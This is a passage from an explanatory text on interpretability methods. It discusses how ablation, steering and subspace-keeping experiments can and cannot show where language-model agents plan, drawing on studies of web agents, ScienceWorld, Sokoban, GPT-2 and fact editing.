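### A web agent, a science simulator and a box puzzle

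Steering a single direction did change most of the targeted choices in one study of a realistic agent, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the web agent discussed earlier, which in 32.6% of its 2,071 recorded actions on live websites tried to use page elements that didn't exist. A linear probe could predict this fault before the agent wrote anything, with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance.

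Steering worked best at layer 17, at the token where the agent began to specify the element. It was much less effective at the end of the prompt, even though the fault was already predictable there. A researcher who steered only at that position could have wrongly concluded that the agent made little use of this information.

The effect also depended on the strength of the push. In the test with a different layout for the action list, pushing along the same direction corrected 19.4% of the invented actions at a strength of 10, 41.9% at 20 and 58.1% at 40. Testing only at a strength of 10 would have greatly underestimated the effect. To find out how specific the effect is to this direction, a researcher would also need to measure how many invented actions a push of the same length in a random direction corrects.

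The evidence from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of school science experiments, is weaker. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to carry out ScienceWorld tasks. They scored each step by letting the agent continue from it several times and averaging the final rewards. They labelled steps with clearly high averages as successes and those with clearly low averages as failures, then trained probes to distinguish the two.

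Kaur and colleagues then computed a direction from failing runs towards successful ones and added it once, at the third step, where the two kinds of run began to diverge. Accuracy rose by 1.1%. They call the result preliminary, and their main experiments don't include a random direction for comparison. The test sets contained 360 tasks of familiar kinds and 165 of unfamiliar kinds, so a gain of this size could come from a few tasks. The direction may also encode how easy the task is, since easy tasks lead to more successful runs.

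Experiments outside language models provide evidence that a network's plan can be both read and changed. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) summarises experiments by Bush and colleagues on a network that learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to their targets. Bush and colleagues found that the network represented its planned moves and refined these representations as it computed. They could make it follow a longer route instead of a shorter one by intervening with directions taken from probes.

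This is stronger evidence of control than the grid-world studies provide, but the intervention inserted a plan, so it doesn't show that the original directions were necessary. The network also has no written reasoning from which to recover its plan. Du and Chung asked teams of AI agents to rediscover the Sokoban findings without access to the original paper. The agents generally found concepts similar to the original ones but had trouble using them to change the network's behaviour.

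### When either of two copies is enough

Suppose a maze agent stores the plan "fetch the key" along one direction at the end of the prompt and along another at its newest token. A later layer sends the agent to the key if either copy of the plan is present. Without ablation, the agent always fetches the key when it needs to.

| Copy at the end of the prompt | Copy at the newest token | Runs in which the agent fetches the key |
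|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 100% |
| Removed | Intact | 100% |
| Intact | Removed | 100% |
| Removed | Removed | 0% |

When later layers can use either of two copies, the agent needs at least one of them, but removing one at a time will have no effect. A researcher who runs only those tests may wrongly conclude that neither copy matters. In Jiang's earlier example, later layers read only one of the two copies, so removing the other does nothing.

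The check is to remove the copies together and compare the result with the separate removals:

joint effect = harm(both) − harm(first) − harm(second).

In the example, this is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 percentage points. The control must also remove a pair of random directions at the same two places. Otherwise, the joint removal is a larger edit than its control, and general damage could explain the difference.

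Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 candidate directions form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Applying iterative nullspace projection, described earlier, at several layers and tokens takes less compute. This removes the copies that a linear probe can read, which may include some that the agent never uses.

The web agent is a real example of redundancy. Aghzal and colleagues added noise to the activations for the list of available actions, expecting this to change the agent's choice. It did so only when the list was the agent's sole source for the element. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its action history. Corrupting only the list would therefore have understated the list's importance. To test whether the agent depended on the information, a researcher would have to corrupt both sources. A written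 plan can also serve as a second copy, which is another reason to run the ablations both with and without its text.

### Compensation after damage

The second copy in the maze example was there from the start. In other cases, a component contributes little until another is ablated, and then it contributes more. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, discussed earlier, are an example.

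Suppose the correct move has a score of 10, of which 6 comes directly from the planning direction and 4 from other components. If the other components stay the same, removing the direction lowers the score to 4. If they increase their contribution to 8, the score falls only to 8, and the agent probably still makes the right move. The drop of 2 then understates the direction's direct contribution of 6.

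To detect compensation, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the outputs of all later components at their values from the intact run. This measures the direct effect of the removal, which is a loss of 6 in the example. The ordinary ablation showed a loss of only 2, so later components made up the other 4. A large direct effect means the direction did contribute to the choice, even though the agent could make the same choice without it. The researcher can then remove the backup components as well and see whether the behaviour fails.

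The frozen run holds components at the outputs they had without the ablation, so it doesn't realistically represent the damaged agent. It also misses any effect the direction normally has through later components. A direction that works entirely through them will have a direct effect of zero, so a null result in the frozen run doesn't show that the direction is unused.

An agent can also recover from a planning error by using new observations. If an ablation makes it take a wrong turn, the next observation shows its new position, and it may find a good route from there. Its success rate could stay the same even though it plans worse at the start. Scoring the first move, as described earlier, would reveal the worse planning, as would limiting the agent to the number of steps in the shortest route.

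### Weak interventions and small samples

An ablation may also have no effect because it didn't remove the plan. Researchers can check this by training new probes on activations from the ablated runs, including at later layers and other tokens. If a new probe can still decode the plan, the null result is weak evidence about whether the agent needs it. If neither linear nor nonlinear probes can decode the plan and the agent still chooses well, that is better evidence that the agent doesn't need the plan in a form those probes can detect.

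Removing one direction may also be too little, as Wang and Reid's experiment suggested, so a null result should lead to tests that remove more directions, each test with its own matched control. Testing only one layer or one group of tokens can also miss an effect, as the web agent's steering results show.

A small sample can hide a real effect even when the intervention works. Mehta and Datta added a direction associated with the written plan to the activations of their household agent. Over five runs of 30 tasks, the success rate went from 54.7% to 56.0%, with a 95% interval for the change of −8.0 to +11.3 percentage points. This null result is compatible with a loss of 8 points or a gain of 11, so it can't show that the direction has no practical effect.

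Before running the test, researchers should decide the smallest effect that would matter. If that is 5 points, they can treat a null result as evidence of no important effect only when the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. Mehta and Datta's interval extends almost 10 points on either side of its centre. Narrowing it to 3 points on either side would take about ten times as many tasks, or roughly 300, if the new tasks varied as much as the old ones.

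Mehta and Datta also tried stronger doses, which lowered success by 3.3 points. Changing the contributions of individual attention heads raised success by 3.3 points at one strength and lowered it by 4.4 points at double that strength. At a much higher strength, the agent could no longer end its output normally. Increasing the dose is therefore of limited help with a null result, because it may cause general damage before any effect on planning becomes clear.

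### Positive controls

A positive control is an intervention that should have an effect if the experiment is working. Okcu and colleagues point out that they had no known steering direction to use as one, so they could not tell whether their method was too weak to change the model's moves or whether they had chosen the wrong direction.

Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiments could provide a positive control for ablations. Removing one or two directions reduced accuracy on short logical arguments to about chance, while keeping only those directions left it at 96–99%. A researcher testing the same model as a maze agent could insert some of these arguments into the agent's runs and remove the logic directions using the planning test's code. If the agent still answered correctly, something about its prompt, the ablation code or the choice of tokens would be making the intervention ineffective.

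Low-rank edits can also have measurable effects over long answers. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) swapped an eight-dimensional part of the activations between an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning and the same model before that training, while the models answered problems from a mathematics competition. The chosen subspace distinguished a mode with explicit thinking from one without it. Putting the earlier model's values into the trained model reduced accuracy by 11.7 percentage points more than the same swap along eight principal components. The paper fixed the number of dimensions, the layers and this comparison before any competition results were available. The problems did not involve an environment, but the result makes it less plausible that every small edit loses its effect as a model writes.

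A positive control should be about as hard to detect as the effect under test. The all-layer patch by Arghal and colleagues worked every time, but it replaced so much of the model's computation that it could not show whether the experiment would detect the removal of two directions. A better control would be a copy of the agent trained to pass its choice between key and exit through one known direction. Removing different fractions of the activation's component along that direction would show how small an effect the experiment can detect. This would still not guarantee that the experiment could detect a plan spread over many layers.

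The random-direction control sometimes provides a partial check on whether an ablation is large enough to affect behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models that process sequences of brackets. A probe could read distances in the bracket structure. Removing two, four or eight of the directions it used had no effect on behaviour, but removing the same number of random directions caused large drops in accuracy. The null result is more informative than usual because removing that many directions could do harm.

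The activations in those models had only 64 dimensions, so eight random directions covered an eighth of the space. In a large language model, removing eight random directions usually has almost no effect, so the researcher needs a separate positive control. Even in the small models, the harm from random removals doesn't rule out a second copy of the distance information. The paper also removed larger subspaces and found that, up to rank 32, removing the probe's directions still did much less damage than removing random ones. This makes it less likely that the models used distance information spread over a few more directions.

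The agent must also be able to do the task before the ablation. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how models represent future states, recommends testing this first, because a null result means little if the model chooses almost at random. If an agent cannot use the maze's rules, it has no planning performance for the ablation to reduce, though competence alone doesn't show that the model plans.

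The same framework gives an example of a faulty target. The researchers first planned to decode the final state of the route the model had not chosen. In all 300 of their pilot problems, this target matched the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could succeed without any representation of a route. They replaced the target with an intermediate state before studying the activations. If they had ablated the directions for the original target, a null result might have shown only that the model did not need one printed number.

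## What degraded performance shows about where planning happens

Suppose an ablation test gives the predicted result. Removing two directions makes a maze agent stop fetching the key it needs, and no control accounts for the failure. A researcher might then argue as follows:

1. Removing the directions harms planning.
2. Matched random removals do not.
3. General damage does not explain the difference.
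4. Therefore, the agent needs the directions in order to plan.
5. Therefore, planning is located in the directions.

Statements 1 to 3 are experimental results. If they hold, statement 4 follows for the model, tasks and intervention tested. Statement 5 does not follow. A chess player who can't see the board will play badly, even though planning doesn't happen in the eyes.

The last step also conflicts with how a transformer works. A direction in the residual stream can carry part of a plan between the blocks that do the computing, but it can't compare two routes. To conclude that planning happens in a particular part of the model, a researcher needs at least three more premises. The first is that the directions carry the intermediate contents of planning, such as possible routes and their consequences, and not just its inputs or outputs. The second is that particular blocks use these contents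 to choose a route. The third is that no other part of the model does the same job.

### Other roles the directions could play

The directions may carry an input to planning, such as the agent's position or, as in the earlier example, the positions of the walls. To test whether they carry the agent's position, the researcher can replace the component along the directions with its value from a run in which the agent stands somewhere else. If they do, the agent should make moves that would be right from that other position, because it can still plan but has the wrong information. The researcher can also ask the agent which row it is in. Its answer should become less accurate if the ablation removes the position, but not if it removes only the plan.

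Directions can also carry the result of a computation from one part of a model to another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a well-understood case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of some milk, and it should complete the sentence with the recipient's name, "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The paper identifies a single direction after layer 8 that carries the signal. Swapping the component along this direction between sentences with opposite name orders made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. But the direction only carries the signal from the heads that produce it to the heads that do the copying.

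In a maze agent, a swap can show whether the directions carry a finished move or an earlier stage of the plan. The experimenter copies the component along these directions from a run where the key is to the left into a run where the key is to the right. If the directions carry the move "left", the agent will go left, away from its own key. If they carry the subgoal "fetch the key", it will go right. The recipient run should be one where the agent would otherwise head for the exit, so that a change of course towards the key shows that later layers have worked out a route from the inserted subgoal.

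A third possibility is that the directions switch planning on without encoding any particular plan. The component along them should then be about the same in every maze where the agent plans, whichever route it chooses. Swapping the component between two such mazes, or replacing it with its average over steps where the agent plans, should have no effect. Setting it to zero, however, might stop the planning. If the directions encoded the plan itself, both the swap and the average would disrupt the agent's choices.

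Finally, planning may share the directions with many other tasks. For example, the directions might help the model keep track of several facts at once, which it also has to do in mental arithmetic or when following a long story. Anthropic's J-space ablations harmed cipher decoding and analogies as well as sonnet writing, which is consistent with this explanation. The researcher can test it with tasks that involve no planning but use memory similarly and are equally hard for the intact model. If the ablation harms those tasks as much as planning, the directions are not specific to planning, even though the agent needs them to plan.

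### What lesion studies can and cannot show

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they infer a brain region's function from the effects of damage to it. If a patient fails task A but not task B, the damaged region may be specific to A, or A may simply be harder. A second patient who fails B but not A rules out the explanation that A is simply harder. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

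A researcher could look for one in a maze agent by ablating two sets of directions and scoring two tasks. One task asks for the first move in a new maze, and the other asks the agent to carry out a route it has been given. An ideal result might look like this:

| Directions removed | Correct first move | Given route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Set A | 35% | 78% |
| Set B | 77% | 33% |

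Finding a route and following one don't depend on exactly the same things. If finding a route were just a harder version of following one, ablating set B should have harmed the first move at least as much as it harmed following the given route, and it didn't. Critics of double dissociation point out that this doesn't show that each task has its own module. Finding a route requires reading the map, keeping track of the goal and comparing options, and losing any of these abilities could produce the results in the row for set A.

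Choosing which damaged systems to report can also make functions look more separate than they are. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a fictional neuropsychologist tests a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few whose only problem is with video. All of them have damage to the video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video. She is right, and lucky that the computer has a separate part for video, but she still can't explain how the computer works.

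A processor chip has no separate part for each game it runs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the 3,510-transistor chip from an early Atari console. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

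Some of these transistors seemed specific to a single game, but they belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and the pattern would probably change with a different set of games. Even a perfect double dissociation, where only Donkey Kong needs one transistor and only Space Invaders needs another, wouldn't show that either transistor is specialized for its game. These lesions were cleaner than almost any ablation of a language model, because each one removed one known part and the chip behaved deterministically.

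Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had performed a single operation over and over. Planning researchers can do something similar with the mazes described earlier, which differ only in how much look-ahead they require. If an ablation does more harm in mazes that require more look-ahead, that pattern is easier to tie to a particular operation than a general drop in maze performance. The ablation could still have caused it by removing an input that matters more when the agent has to look further ahead.

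### Keeping only the chosen directions

Instead of removing a subspace, a researcher can keep it and remove everything else at that layer:

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ),

where the columns of U span the subspace and μ is an average activation. If the model still does the task, the subspace carries enough information for the remaining layers to finish it.

In their study of short logical arguments, Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the smallest subspace that passes this test at each layer. Deeper layers generally required fewer directions, and in Qwen3-8B, two were enough at layer 22 of 36. However, the earlier layers had all run normally before the ablation. By layer 21, a linear probe could tell valid arguments from invalid ones almost perfectly, and the two kinds also separated within the two-dimensional subspace.

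The subspace may therefore have encoded only the verdict, which a single number could represent. If so, the number of directions would have fallen because the model replaced the details of the argument with its conclusion. In Gemma-4-12B, activations in the corresponding subspace clustered by the form of the argument, which suggests that the subspace encoded more than a verdict. Neither result shows that the inference took place in the subspace.

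Performance on a multi-step deduction test, which is closer to planning, fell both when the researchers removed the logic subspace and when they kept only that subspace. Solving those problems seems to require both the subspace and something outside it. A maze agent would probably also do worse in both cases, because it has to read the map and write a valid command as well as plan. If it fails with only its supposed planning directions intact, the plan may still be there.

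A failed search for a small subspace is weak evidence that none exists. In Qwen, one entry of the activation held 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards, and the search stalled at layers 6 to 14. At layer 6, it succeeded once the researchers forced the kept subspace to include two large entries. The subspace sizes they report are therefore upper limits on the size needed.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 70B examples that paired descriptions with words, then had it name the thing that a new description referred to. They looked for a subspace whose structure persisted from the middle layers to the late ones. Keeping only this subspace at one layer left performance almost unchanged, except near the end of the model, so the subspace was sufficient at most layers. Removing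 it at the most sensitive layers lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, cutting its probability by a factor of more than 2.7. But performance did not collapse, so the subspace was only partly necessary, and Xu and colleagues infer that the model had other ways to reach the answer.

They also tested what information the subspace carried by corrupting one part of the prompt and restoring only the subspace from an intact run. When they corrupted the new description, restoring the subspace at around layer 42 recovered 98% of the lost log-probability. When they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, restoring it at around layer 40 recovered 91%. In a planning test, a researcher could corrupt the map, the goal or the record of past moves in the same way to find which inputs reach the planning directions.

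Xu and colleagues used random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as a control, and these had much smaller effects. Random subspaces are a very weak control in a test that keeps only a subspace and removes the rest. Keeping 100 random directions out of 8,192 preserves on average about 1.2% of an activation's squared length, so the model will fail regardless of what information the removed directions carry. Keeping the same number of top principal components would be a stricter comparison. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose a similar comparison as future work, to test whether selected principal components could match their trained subspace.

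### Different directions can pass the same tests

A direction can pass both tests without being the one the model uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives x again. The first number doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. The output therefore comes entirely from the third.

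The paper's experiments swap activations between inputs, but removing or keeping directions exposes the same problem. With an input of 5, the activation is (5, 0, 5) and the output should be 5:

| Direction | Output after removing it | Output when keeping only it |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 5 | 0 |
| Second number | 5 | 0 |
| Third number | 0 | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second numbers | 0 | 5 |

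The mixed direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activation's component along it is (2.5, 2.5, 0), so removing that component leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5). The output is then 2 × (−2.5) + 5 = 0. The first number varies with the input, and the edit carries this variation into the dormant second number, which then cancels the real signal from the third. Judged by these tests alone, the mixed direction is both necessary and sufficient, yet it is at right angles to the third number's direction.

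Infinitely many other directions also pass both tests in this network, so passing the tests doesn't identify a unique subspace, even with perfect scores and no noise. Researchers would need further experiments to find which earlier parts of the model write to a direction and which later parts read from it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to train one direction inside the feedforward block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They swapped activations along each direction and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

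| What the researchers swapped | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the feedforward direction is the part that the block's output matrix ignores. For the residual-stream direction, the researchers used the part that the name-copying heads ignore. Most of the feedforward direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and swapping the whole block did not reduce the preference. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They conclude that the block contributes little to the task and that swapping the direction activated a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks.

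Editing the residual stream is safer because everything passed between layers at a token position goes through it, so no signal at that position can bypass the edit. Most planning ablations edit the residual stream, which makes this problem less likely, but there could still be unusual pathways in later layers, such as the ones Liu and Chen planted.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a model's activations normally vary in directions that the next component ignores, so a disconnected part is not evidence that an explanation is false. Their main example is the third number in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of this direction also lies where the output weights cancel out. When they removed that part and swapped in an input of 5 for an input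 of 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5, so this check makes the genuine direction look illusory too.

The objection works against the check as Makelov and colleagues applied it. After removing the disconnected part, they did not rescale what remained to length one. Without rescaling, the swap gives 1.8 for the third number and 2.6 for the mixed direction, so the genuine direction looks worse. With rescaling, it gives 5 for both. Neither version of the check picks out the genuine direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that rotating the three numbers can make the mixed direction look like the faithful one. For real models, they rely on the boundaries between components, which a rotation of this kind would have to cross.

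Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% shift in preference is substantial because a single component rarely decides the answer alone. The two sides are not entirely opposed, as Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Whatever the effect is called, a direction that works only when an experimenter edits it doesn't show where the unedited model plans.

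### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Research on editing facts provides a larger test of whether the effects of an intervention show where something happens in a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two procedures on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly. The first, causal tracing, was used to locate a fact, such as the country a city is in. They added noise to the tokens that named the city, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring feedforward layers from an intact run and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. The second procedure edited one layer's weights to make the model give a chosen false answer.

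The size of the restoration effect at a layer was a poor predictor of editing success there, though the two should rise together if edits work best where the model stores a fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Average editing scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

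Hase and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, which is closer to an ablation. Across all the edits and methods, the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact even though only some do, so an edit to one layer can override information from another. They conclude that tracing estimates where the model carries the information, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer.

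In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits have nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction inside a feedforward block. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001. They therefore suggest that the edits could work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer originally held the fact.

These experiments undermine the common assumption that planning happens wherever ablation harms it most. If removing directions at layer 20 harms planning more than removing them at layer 10, layer 20 is the better place to disrupt the agent, but the planning may still happen at layer 10 or across both layers. The experiments don't show that planning ablations are equally uninformative about location, because they concern single facts and most of them insert an answer instead of removing one.

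### What a competent agent has to remember

An agent can also need information without needing particular directions to represent it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that any agent that performs well enough on certain prediction tasks must keep the relevant distinctions in memory. In these tasks, the agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to a given observation. Its regret is how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance, as a fraction of that best chance.

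Suppose a maze agent stands at a locked door. In one history it has picked up the key, and in another it has not, but its current observation is the same in both. Trying the door works 90% of the time with the key and 10% of the time without it. If the agent's memory is also the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in each. If it bets that the door will open, its regret is 0 with the key and 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89 without it, for an average of 0.44. Betting the other way, or at random, gives the same average.

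Nayebi's theorem generalises this example:

average regret ≥ q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

γ is the distance of the probabilities from 50%, on opposite sides, and q is how often the tasks present a pair of histories that call for opposite bets but that the agent confuses. With γ = 0.4 and q = 1, the limit is 0.44. An agent with regret below this limit must distinguish at least some of these pairs.

The memory in the theorem is any summary of the past on which the agent's choices depend. For a language-model agent, it could be the text in the context, a stored activation on an old token or a pattern spread over thousands of dimensions. The theorem shows that the agent needs the information, while an ablation tests whether it needs one particular representation of it. If the agent still bets well after the ablation, its memory must still distinguish the two histories, so the ablation can't have removed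 that information from the agent as a whole.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents have regret approaching zero on the same tasks and neither remembers more than it needs, then their memories match up to an invertible recoding. One agent's memory can be translated into the other's without loss, but the two may look very different inside. Suppose an agent has to remember whether it has the key and whether the exit is on the left or the right, and encodes the four cases in two numbers:

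| | Exit on the left | Exit on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Does not have the key | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Each case has its own code, so no information is missing. The agent has the key if the two numbers have the same sign. But if all four cases are equally common, the average is (0, 0) both with and without the key, so there is no difference of means and no linear probe can separate the two groups. Another agent could remember the same things by using one number for the key and the other for the exit, and it would have a key direction to remove, unlike the first agent.

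These requirements depend on the tasks. A performance guarantee doesn't require an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test. In Nayebi's analysis of fully observed environments, for example, goals that involve only one attempt at an action don't require an accurate model of the environment. Similarly, an agent that can solve a maze by always walking towards the exit has little need to represent later moves. The theorems also concern what an agent can predict, not how it searches for a course of action, so they don't prove that a competent agent must plan in any particular way.

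### From harm to location

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, stresses the need for care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. Conclusions from removing that information need the same care. The claims below run from weakest to strongest, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a swap can show that some directions carry a usable plan even when the agent has another copy of it and doesn't need those directions.

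| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This intervention harms this task. | Runs with and without the ablation on the same mazes, with uncertainty calculated over whole mazes |
| The harm depends on which directions the researcher removed. | Many control removals, matched on displacement and variance as well as rank |
| The harm affects planning in particular. | Less harm to single steps, to following a given route and to equally hard tasks without planning, and more harm when the maze requires more look-ahead |
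| The agent needs these directions to plan in tasks of this kind. | The same result in new mazes, layouts and output formats, with checks that abnormal activations did not cause it |
| The directions carry the plan. | Swaps that produce the route predicted from the inserted plan, adapted to the new maze, plus tests that rule out an input, a finished move and a switch |
| Particular components compute the plan. | Interventions on the parts that write to and read from the directions, showing which parts represent the options and which choose between them |
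| Planning is located here. | All the evidence for the components, plus tests showing that no other part of the model does the same work across the range of tasks the claim covers |
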